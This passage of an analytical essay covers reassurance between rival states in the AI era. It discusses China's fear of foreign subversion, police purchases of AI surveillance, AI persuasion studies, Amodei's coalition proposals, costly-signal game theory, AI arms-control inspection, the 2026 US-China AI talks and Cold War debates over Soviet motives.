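Rulers have a reason to overstate foreign threats. A government that blames protests on foreign agents can arrest the protesters without answering their complaints. Krickovic lists foreign diversions, such as starting or escalating a conflict abroad, among the tactics leaders use against opposition at home. Document No. 9 treats demands that officials disclose their wealth as part of the same hostile campaign as foreign infiltration, which helps officials who have wealth to hide.

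But the party wrote Document No. 9 as an internal notice, and a Chinese court later sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to prison for leaking it. Rosato considered private deliberations the best evidence of a government's intentions, and an internal notice is closer to these than a speech is. The Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* argues that the document shows China's leaders fear Western ideas more than Western economic or military strength.

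In 2013 ChinaFile's editors were unsure whether the notice reflected the views of the whole leadership or of one faction. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) found that it had set out many of the main themes of Xi's rule, including his hostility to independent civil society and his insistence on party control of the media. The government's fear of losing power also influenced its spending. Its 2013 budget provided about 769 billion yuan for domestic security and 741 billion for defence, although the first figure includes ordinary policing and courts.

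Some foreign plots are also real. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Reuters reported in 2024 that President Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret social media campaign to turn public opinion in China against its government.

The fear is therefore probably sincere, though many of the accusations are exaggerated. Officials who know that their leader fears foreign plots have good reason to report some, and their reports can deepen his fear. But if a ruler mainly needs an enemy to justify repression, reassurance from abroad won't help, because he would lose that justification by accepting it.

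### Preventive repression and AI surveillance

Governments that fear an uprising often act before one begins. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens studied this "preventive repression" with Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici in a 2020 article on Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Around 2017 the government there turned to mass detention and forced re-education of Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. Scholars had mostly attributed this to ethnic unrest and the region's new leadership.

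Greitens and her colleagues added a foreign cause. Between 2014 and 2016, the Chinese government saw evidence that some Uyghurs were in contact with militant groups in Syria and Southeast Asia. It also came to think that Chinese Muslims were more open to such groups than it had believed. It then tried to "inoculate" a whole population against ideas that very few people had acted on. A low level of violence does little to reassure a government that responds to what its people might come to believe.

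AI could make this kind of control easier. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese police agencies used facial recognition. They matched records of local unrest with government purchases and the products of 7,837 AI firms. ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* reports that the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million contracts.

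When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varied), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had bought AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs.

It is harder to show that the AI worked, because the police bought most of it where unrest was already likely. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affected whether people in an area also protested when there were protests elsewhere in China. In areas with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect, and about half as much effect where the police had also bought cameras. AI bought by other local agencies made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't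 just reflect better-run local governments.

The police contracts also helped the AI industry. Two years after receiving its first police contract following unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. An autocracy may therefore be able to increase both control and innovation, although economists have often expected repression to hold innovation back.

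The finding that AI reduces unrest is less certain than the finding that unrest leads governments to buy AI. In the simplest test, it just misses the usual 5% significance threshold, though it passes with some added controls. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

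Prosperity might calm rulers as well, particularly where their legitimacy depends on growth. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer. He writes that this "very much didn't happen", and *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him with approval. A Chinese leader might find some comfort in this. But AI could also put millions of people out of work, and the government might then have more unrest to fear even if the country grew richer.

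### What a rival's lead in AI could do

A government with good surveillance could still worry about a rival's more advanced AI. The rival might use it to persuade the government's citizens, steal the government's secrets, or give people answers that the government forbids.

Two experiments from 2026 give different impressions of how dangerous AI persuasion is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had 3,160 participants use a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point,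 while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

These results should reassure a ruler somewhat. His censors can spot and block a foreign chatbot that openly argues against him, and covert persuasion, which they might miss, seems to achieve little. He could also use open persuasion himself, through chatbots he controls. But covert persuasion might work better over several years or with stronger AI, and a one-point shift across a whole country could matter in a close election. Such a shift probably matters less where people risk prison for acting on their opinions. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot could persuade anyone to take that risk.

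Spying may be the greater worry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer system and make sense of all the messages it found there. He mainly warns about dictators using this ability on their own people, but a foreign intelligence service could also use it against a dictator. It could find officials' hidden bank accounts or learn which generals were unhappy, then publish what it found or use it to recruit spies. A ruler could not easily tell whether this had already happened, so he might suspect innocent colleagues.

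Ordinary use of foreign models is the easiest of these problems to control. China blocks ChatGPT, and since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But if foreign models are much better, a government has to choose between banning them, which gives up some of the growth that its legitimacy may depend on, and letting another country's companies influence what its people read.

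### Amodei's proposal

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI both to gain military superiority over its rivals and to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support for democracy. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. He also hoped that democracies could provide AI services and communication channels that autocracies could not block or monitor.

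The essay therefore combines an offer that appeals to greed with a plan that would alarm any government worried about losing power at home. A reader who already believed Document No. 9 would see uncensored AI from abroad as the infiltration that the party had warned about.

Amodei set out the terms in more detail in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* supports helping democracies "use their intelligence services to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and suggests that autocracy may be unacceptable once AI is powerful enough. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that members of the coalition share chips and the machines for making them, deny both to adversaries, defend each other and spread the economic benefits among themselves. Countries less close to the democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.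 Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would "contain and outcompete" governments that remained committed to repression.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower AI progress so that work on its risks could keep up. It also proposed measures to widen America's lead over China during the next three to five years, but acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. A Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called this contradictory and "hostile". Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so the article may reflect official policy more than private opinion.

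Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, objected on different grounds. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu argues that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI and doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI would provide it. A believable offer to share AI's benefits could answer Liu's concern that companies might hoard them, but it would not answer the Chinese Communist Party's fear for its own survival.

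Amodei has a reason not to reassure autocrats. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and some refuse. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove this limit and make a dictatorship nearly impossible to overthrow, even if it never threatened another country. Someone who accepts this may think keeping such governments insecure is worth some risk of war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

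### Whether a share of the gains could reassure such a government

Suppose a ruler cares about staying in power and about how rich the country is while he rules. To use invented numbers, losing power is worth 0 to him, and ruling at the country's present level of wealth is worth 1. Ruling a much richer country is worth only 1.05, because he already lives very well.

| Option | Chance of keeping power | Value of ruling | Value on average |
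|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Accept a share with no political conditions | 95% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Accept a share and give up AI repression | 75% | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Refuse, while his people see others grow rich | 70% | 1 | 0.70 |

The ruler accepts money without conditions, mostly because prosperity makes him safer. He rejects the conditional offer because it is worthwhile only if he has at least an 86% chance of keeping power. If great wealth raised the value of ruling to 1.5, he would accept the same conditions. An offer like this therefore works best on a ruler who is greedy for wealth and poorly on one mainly concerned with survival.

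In the last row, refusing has become dangerous, so even the conditional offer is better than staying outside. Amodei's coalition would apply roughly this pressure by making membership more attractive and exclusion worse. But the ruler accepts because he has become less safe, and he may look for other ways to protect himself, such as sabotaging the coalition's data centres or starting a crisis abroad in the hope of uniting his people behind him.

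Libya is a discouraging precedent. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and Western governments lifted sanctions and encouraged investment. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO aircraft helped the rebels, who overthrew and killed him. NATO's governments said they were protecting civilians, and Gaddafi had threatened to slaughter his opponents. North Korea's government nonetheless concluded that the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

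A coalition could avoid some of this difficulty by sharing medicines, cheap energy and money without political conditions, and by promising not to support attempts to overthrow the recipient's government. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in 2022 that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system. But no democratic government can promise that its newspapers, activists and technology executives will stop criticising a dictatorship, or that its successor will keep the policy.

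Unconditional sharing could also entrench repression. A government might spend its share on cameras and police AI, which would make it harder for its people to remove. If it had been hostile abroad only because it feared losing power at home, its neighbours could then expect calmer relations, but its citizens would be more repressed. Neighbours of a government that was also greedy would face a richer rival with less to fear from its own people.

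## How a state can show that it only wants safety

Before sharing its gains with a rival, a country has good reason to find out whether the rival is greedy. Asking would not help, because greedy and security-seeking states would both say they want only safety. The country can learn more from the rival's actions, but only if a greedy state would have acted differently.

A state can show that it only wants safety by doing something that a security-seeking state is willing to do but that a greedy state would lose too much by copying. Political scientists call this a costly signal. For example, a state that never meant to invade loses little by scrapping its tanks, while a greedy state loses its means to invade. Wasting money is a poor signal because a greedy state gains more from a trusting rival than a security-seeking state does, so it would waste more to win that trust.

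### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd modelled reassurance as a game with two rounds, in which each state's first decision can reveal what it wants before the second. In the simplest model of mistrust, a security-seeking state gets 1 from mutual peace, 0.5 from attacking a peaceful rival, 0 if both attack and −9 if only its rival attacks. A greedy state has the same payoffs, except that it gets G, which is more than 1, from attacking a peaceful rival.

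The second round is the main decision. The first is a similar decision with different stakes, such as whether to pull troops back from a border, and s is its size relative to the second. If s is 0.5, every payoff in the first round is half as large. Suppose that only security-seeking states cooperate in the first round, and that they stay peaceful in the second only if both sides cooperated in the first. With mistrust μ, the average payoffs over both rounds are:

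| | Cooperates in the first round | Does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking state** | (1 − μ)(s + 1) − 9μs | 0.5(1 − μ)s |
| **Greedy state** | (1 − μ)(s + G) − 9μs | (1 − μ)Gs |

The signal works if the security-seeking state does better by cooperating but the greedy one does not. With 20% mistrust, G = 1.5 and s = 0.55, it narrowly works, because the security-seeking state gets 0.25 by cooperating and 0.22 otherwise, while the greedy state gets 0.65 by cooperating and 0.66 otherwise. A much larger first step would be too dangerous for the security-seeking state, whose rival might be greedy. If the step were smaller, a greedy state would cooperate at first to win its rival's trust and then attack.

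| Mistrust on each side | Sizes of first step that work if G = 1.5 | If G = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00–2.00 | 1.00–2.00 |
| 15% | 0.72–0.92 | 0.65–0.92 |
| 20% | 0.55–0.57 | 0.47–0.57 |
| 30% | None | 0.28–0.30 |

All of these levels of mistrust are above the 5% cutoff, so the states would fight if they had only the main decision to make. The more they mistrust each other, the smaller the first step has to be, because a greedy state is less confident of finding a trusting victim and will give up less to reach one. This fits Kydd's advice to start small and build up.

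Kydd's main condition is that security-seeking states must be willing to take greater risks for cooperation than greedy ones. Here that condition fails when mistrust exceeds 22% if G is 1.5, or 42% if G is 1.1. Abundance could therefore make reassurance easier even if it only weakened greed, because a greedy state would gain less from bluffing.

Abundance could make some signals that a state only wants safety worthless. If a country's factories could replace its tanks in a month, even a greedy state could scrap them and lose almost nothing. To be convincing, a state would have to give up something it could not quickly get back, such as a mountain pass or the secrecy of its weapons programme.

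The table also shows why sceptics such as Rosato doubt that signals can help much. At 20% mistrust, the first step must be between 0.55 and 0.57, and no government can measure its rival's fears that precisely.

### What talk alone can do

Economists call promises that require no sacrifice "cheap talk". In the game above, a state that has decided to attack out of fear gets 0.5 if its rival stays peaceful and 0 if it doesn't. Every state would therefore promise peace whatever it planned to do, and nobody would learn anything from the promises.

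Talk is more useful in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race. If committed hawks are rare enough, states can almost always avoid the race by exchanging messages first. This is only one possible equilibrium. In another, everyone expects the messages to be meaningless, so nobody has a reason to listen to them.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) is less optimistic. In its model, small misperceptions are enough to prevent cooperation, and in many situations letting the states talk first does not restore it. The two models make different assumptions about what states are unsure of, so talk probably helps more in some rivalries than in others.

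A leader's statements can also reveal what the leader wants if lying has consequences. In the model in *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, companies that expect two countries to cooperate make expensive changes to prepare for it, and a leader who falsely promised cooperation has to answer for the waste. This works only if companies believe the promise enough to spend money on it.

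### Gorbachev's signals

The end of the Cold War is the best-known case of successful reassurance. In the early 1980s, Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and doubted that it would honour an arms treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and began a series of reassuring steps that mostly grew larger over time. In May 1988, Reagan stood in Red Square and said that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era.

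| Date | What Gorbachev's government did | What a greedy Soviet Union would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile | Some control at home |
| 1986–1988 | Let about 80,000 people emigrate in 1988, up from a thousand or two in 1986 | Some control at home |
| December 1987 | Agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones, and to admit inspectors | Missiles that threatened Western Europe |
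| December 1988 | Announced a cut of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return | Much of its ability to launch a surprise attack |
| Late 1989 | Let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall | Most of its sphere of influence |

Kydd regards the 1987 missile treaty as the first important costly signal. It covered only a few per cent of American and Soviet nuclear weapons, so it fits his advice to start small.

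But Western leaders had begun to change their minds before the treaty. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. When Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in late 1987, journalists noticed that she gave his reforms almost as much weight as the arms talks.

One advantage of domestic reform as a first step is that a rival can do little to exploit it. Sakharov's return to Moscow did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack. A government can therefore take this step even when it thinks its rival is very probably greedy.

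But domestic policy is only loosely related to foreign aims, since a government can free its dissidents and still want its neighbour's land. A policy also doesn't have to be liberal to reassure other states. After the 1961 military coup in South Korea, Park Chung-hee calmed American doubts about him partly by suppressing communists.

The Soviet military cuts were also ambiguous, because the economy was in trouble and a greedy government might have made the same cuts to save money and recover its strength. The loss of Eastern Europe is much harder to explain this way, but it came more than a year after Reagan's remark in Red Square. His change of mind therefore depended on earlier, weaker signals, and perhaps on his personal impression of Gorbachev.

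Other authoritarian governments are unlikely to copy Gorbachev's domestic reforms, because those reforms helped end Communist Party rule in the Soviet Union. The Chinese Communist Party's Document No. 9 lists much of what reassured the West about Gorbachev as dangers to the party, including a freer press and open criticism of the party's past.

### Whether observers learn from signals

A signal works only if the other side interprets it correctly. In Yoder and Haynes' laboratory test of Kydd's model, participants responded to signals in the directions he predicted, but this was usually not enough to bring peace when initial trust was low.

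In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) studied how people interpret a real signal, the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In two survey experiments with members of the American public, the people most likely to change their beliefs about Iran were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and his colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to dismiss evidence that conflicts with one's general outlook.

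Some of this could happen without any bias. Suppose a security-seeking state would send a certain signal 80% of the time and a greedy state 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially puts the chance that the state is greedy at 50% should lower it to 20% after seeing the signal, while someone who starts at 95% should lower it only to 83%. Both have become more trusting, but the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 63. The second person would need to see two more such signals to drop below 25%.

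Officials know more about a rival than the public does, but they can be just as committed to their views. A government that wants to reassure a rival should probably expect its first few signals to have little effect on the people who most need reassurance.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Inspections can let a state prove things that it can't credibly promise. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why states seldom agree to inspections. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also show their own government where that state is weak.

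Governments have good reason to worry about letting rivals inspect their weapons. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover in the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons. In a laboratory arms race, players fought much more often when they could count each other's rockets.

This trade-off also makes it hard to learn anything from a refusal. A state may turn inspectors away because it is greedy and cheating, or because it is frightened and weak.

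Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. They think the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear power is relatively easy to inspect because it occupies a few special buildings, and a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

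The same AI model might plan deliveries or air raids. To check how a country used it, inspectors might need to see the model's algorithms, its training data and the systems that ran it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to be useful would expose too much. They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify. For instance, an ordinary cargo ship could carry missiles and sail without a crew.

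They think governments can partly reverse this trend. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members would, for example, run military AI on separate hardware and networks or build an identifying mark into it. Companies might join to keep access to government customers, much as American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

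But an identifying mark proves only that a marked system is military. An unmarked system could be military too, because a state that planned to cheat would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel could work only if secret cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. The cartel would therefore be least useful if one AI breakthrough could decide a war. Drexler's hopes for verification face the same problem, unless inspectors can learn that a weapon is harmless without learning how it works.

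### Superintelligence as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the usual case for racing to build it, which assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and mainly want to survive. They argue that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A losing rival might attack before the system was finished, the developers might lose control of it, and if they kept control, they could become powerful enough to overthrow their own government.

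Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These payoffs imply a mistrust cutoff of 89%, meaning that a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race.

The cutoff is so high because losing the race is only slightly worse than both sides racing. If the loser got −100 instead of 0, the cutoff would fall to about 7%. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that points to a low cutoff, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds the system. To change that decision, inspections would have to bring the chance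 of a Chinese project below 10%.

They think inspectors could do this. They agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. States could keep these separate from their military computers. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed far fewer chips.

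A more basic limit of Katzke and Futerman's argument is that it assumes both states want only safety. A greedy state might value world domination enough to accept the dangers of a race, and it would then race whenever it thought it could escape detection. Katzke and Futerman show that two security-seeking states have strong reasons to avoid the race, but each would still need evidence that the other is also security-seeking.

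### Reassurance and reward

In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller considers how a state that leads in AI could persuade its rivals not to attack its data centres. It can protect the data centres, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by reassuring and rewarding its rivals. This third approach might include joint research, openness about what its AI systems are for, or even leaving its data centres exposed to attack, so that rivals could punish it if it misused its lead.

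Mueller warns that a bad reputation changes slowly and that observers trust actions more than words. He also thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, because each side then has something to lose by breaking the agreement.

Some of these measures conflict, since a country can't both protect its data centres and leave them exposed. Sharing technology to calm a rival may also make that rival more dangerous. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in measures such as spreading computing over more sites, which makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. The American government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies have commercial reasons to promise investors dramatic results.

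### The US-China talks of 2026

Between September and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments made several promises about AI. The talks began in New York, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that after Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

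The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said on American television that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all major military actions that use AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

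| Step | What it has cost so far | Would a greedy state do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Officials' time | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | Almost nothing until somebody reports one | Yes |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Little, without published details | Yes |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Little, without inspections | Yes, since a human can order an invasion |

By Kydd's standard, these promises reveal little about motives, because a greedy state could make them almost as easily as one that only wants safety. The most expensive recent action was more likely to alarm China than reassure it. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, although Roytburg had reported in September that looser limits were among Xi's main requests. This doesn't show that the United States is greedy, because a frightened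 state would also keep its best chips from a rival. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's remark that American companies had to keep their technological lead, which gave China no reason to feel safer either.

Mixed messages further weakened the promises. In September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while his treasury secretary was proposing new arrangements with China. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, which requires China to give up nothing and makes it look responsible. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July, before the talks began, that the United States wanted them because it feared losing the AI race. If Chinese officials believed this, they would have seen even a sincere American offer as a sign of weakness.

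The leaders' friendliness is also weak evidence. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but that assurance did not cover their successors. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, suggested starting with farm trade because it was relatively easy and could build trust. This resembles Kydd's advice, but a small step is informative only if a greedy state would refuse it, and a greedy China would also buy soybeans.

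Dario Amodei made a similar proposal to the UN Security Council in September. He wanted countries to begin with agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to check each other's compliance. Agreeing to the ban would reveal little about a state's motives, since a greedy state also has reason to fear an epidemic, but accepting inspectors would reveal more.

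The incident channel may be useful even if it reveals nothing about motives. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two peaceful states recover from a misread action if both know about the mistake. Suppose an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident. The United States could quickly tell China that nobody had ordered the attack, and China could explain how it had interpreted the event.

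Using the channel would also be the first step in these talks that required a real sacrifice. A government that reported such an accident would admit it had lost control of its own technology, and it might reveal a weakness its rival could exploit. A greedy state might still report small accidents to win trust, but it would be more reluctant to report one that exposed a secret weapons programme.

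## Whether the Soviet Union was expansionist or defensive

Governments rarely find out whether they read a rival's signals correctly. The Cold War is nearly an exception, because after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, historians could read many of the papers its leaders had written for one another. Rosato thought outsiders almost never get this kind of evidence. The archives have ruled out some answers, but historians still disagree about whether Stalin was greedy or afraid, a question they should have settled by now if anyone can learn a state's motives after the event.

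### Three schools and the Soviet archives

The first historians of the Cold War, whom later writers call orthodox, mostly shared the American government's view that the Soviet Union was trying to expand and that the United States acted to protect Western Europe. Revisionists such as William Appleman Williams and Gabriel Kolko argued that the United States was the one expanding, because American capitalism needed open markets everywhere, including Eastern Europe, and that the Soviet Union was resisting absorption into an economy the United States would dominate. From the 1970s, post-revisionists gave more weight to fear, misjudgement and domestic politics on both sides.

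Few historians argue that the United States and the Soviet Union were both greedy. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, finds this odd, because historians readily describe states of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that way. He suspects that people are uncomfortable telling a story in which neither side deserves sympathy. If he is right, some of the disagreement comes from that discomfort rather than from the evidence.

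Historians have found no serious plan in the Soviet archives for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, so the most alarming orthodox view now looks wrong. They have also become more willing to believe that Soviet leaders meant what they said about communism. But Soviet documents can't refute the revisionists, whose main claims are about American motives. The London Review of Books' review of *We Now Know* also says that Western governments still keep most of their own secrets, and questions whether the Moscow documents overturn the older picture. A history of the debate by the British Association for American Studies says that new schools of thought have joined it, but the earlier ones remain.

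### What Stalin might have settled for

John Lewis Gaddis, once a leading post-revisionist, moved much closer to the orthodox view in *We Now Know* (1997). According to American Diplomacy's review (1999), Gaddis argues that the two superpowers would have been rivals anyway, but that their rivalry took the form it did mainly because Stalin equated security with territory. Stalin also regarded conciliation as weakness, and he imposed on the countries his army occupied the same total control he had used against supposed enemies at home.

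Gaddis's view has some support from inside the Soviet government. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister who still held a senior post, privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would only lead to further Soviet demands.

Melvyn Leffler, another leading historian of the period, objected that Gaddis had called a cold war unavoidable under Stalin without looking closely at what Stalin did. Leffler read the new evidence as showing that Soviet leaders cared mostly about protecting their borders and their rule, and much less about world revolution. He told William Ferris, in *New Perspectives on the Cold War*, that Western estimates had greatly exaggerated Soviet power. Leffler had earlier been more cautious. *Thank Gaddis*, a hostile account of his work, quotes him as saying that Soviet motives "remain unknowable" and that he had therefore concentrated on the United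 States.

Vojtech Mastny's *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity* (1996) describes Stalin's fear as real but impossible to relieve through any gain. The Los Angeles Times (1997) preferred its account of Stalin's foreign policy to Gaddis's. On this account, Stalin sought security, but if nothing could make him feel safe, his neighbours faced much the same demands as a greedy ruler would have made. Jervis says that trying to conciliate a state that cannot be made to feel safe is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

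Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov doubt that anyone can neatly separate the two motives. In *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), they describe a "revolutionary-imperial paradigm" in which Soviet leaders wanted both a secure empire and the spread of communism. A new communist neighbour served both aims, so the leaders seldom had to choose between them.

Radchenko, in *To Run the World* (2024), ranks the wish for recognition first among Soviet motives. He had argued in an earlier lecture, *Bullies* (Radchenko, 2017), that Stalin wanted above all to have his wartime gains accepted as legitimate, and that only the United States could grant him that legitimacy. In August 1945, for instance, Stalin signed a treaty with China's Nationalist government instead of backing Mao Zedong's communists. The treaty rested on the agreements he had made with Roosevelt and Churchill at Yalta that February,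 so it gave his gains in Asia an American approval that Mao could not provide.

Radchenko's account seems hopeful in one respect, because a rival gives up much less by granting recognition than by ceding territory. But he also thinks that Soviet leaders wanted two kinds of recognition that were hard to combine. They wanted the United States to treat them as equals and communists elsewhere to accept them as leaders of the world revolution. Friendship with the Americans exposed them to the charge that they had betrayed the revolution. In *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower*, Pomar, Stoner and colleagues discuss Radchenko's book, and Mark Pomar objects that its emphasis on power and prestige overlooks other key factors.

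### Eastern Europe, 1944–48

The Red Army drove the Germans out of most of Eastern Europe in 1944 and 1945. Roosevelt hoped Stalin would accept loose control there, with governments that ran their own domestic affairs but never threatened the Soviet Union. Finland later had roughly this relationship with Moscow.

Jervis thinks that both superpowers might have accepted such an arrangement, but that it could not have lasted. Stalin tolerated almost no dissent, and most of the local populations were deeply hostile to the Soviet Union. Unlike Finland, these countries lacked political organisations strong enough to sustain a government that Moscow could accept without controlling it. A free election in Poland would probably have produced a government that Stalin considered dangerous. He therefore had both a defensive and an imperial reason to rig the election, and the rigging alone doesn't show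 which mattered more.

Until 1947 Stalin allowed coalition governments in much of Eastern Europe, and Hungary held a fairly open election in 1945. He also kept to his understanding with the West by giving no support to the communists in Greece's civil war. This restraint is weak evidence for Leffler's view that Stalin's aims were limited, since Gaddis can reply that a patient expansionist would also have waited.

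By the end of 1948, communists had taken full control of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. A chapter summary of *To Run the World* dates the turning point to 1947, when Stalin realised that the left-leaning coalitions he sponsored could not win elections. On this account, he then began to put security ahead of legitimacy, choosing obedient neighbours over American approval because he could no longer have both.

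### The Turkish Straits and Iran, 1945–46

Soviet pressure on Turkey and Iran is harder to explain as a search for a buffer against Germany. In 1945 Stalin's government demanded bases on the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. It also wanted two provinces that Russia had ruled before the First World War. In Iran, Soviet troops stayed past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946 while Moscow supported separatists in the north and pressed for an oil concession.

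Stalin backed down over both Iran and Turkey. He withdrew his troops from Iran in the spring of 1946 after American and British protests and an Iranian promise of oil, and he stopped pressing Turkey after American warships arrived in the Mediterranean.

Each case has a defensive explanation. An enemy fleet could enter the Black Sea through the Straits, and Western powers wanted Iranian oil too. Jervis still thinks that success would probably have led to further Soviet gains, and that Stalin could hardly have missed this. He also notes that Stalin held back mainly where he expected strong resistance. This restraint is weak evidence of limited aims, because a cautious greedy state would behave the same way.

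Stalin also wanted to administer part of Libya, a former Italian colony. Radchenko sees no economic or defensive need for this and thinks Stalin wanted it because great powers had colonies in Africa. A Mediterranean port might have been useful to the Soviet navy, but it's hard to see how the Soviet Union needed one to be safe.

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that Stalin's policies towards Turkey and Iran had been "a stupidity", because they had driven both countries towards the United States and Britain. But as Jervis points out, Khrushchev did not say whether Stalin had been wrong to want more influence or had only pursued it clumsily. His remark shows that the policies made the Soviet Union less safe, which could be true of either a greedy or a frightened state.

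### Why Moscow refused Marshall aid

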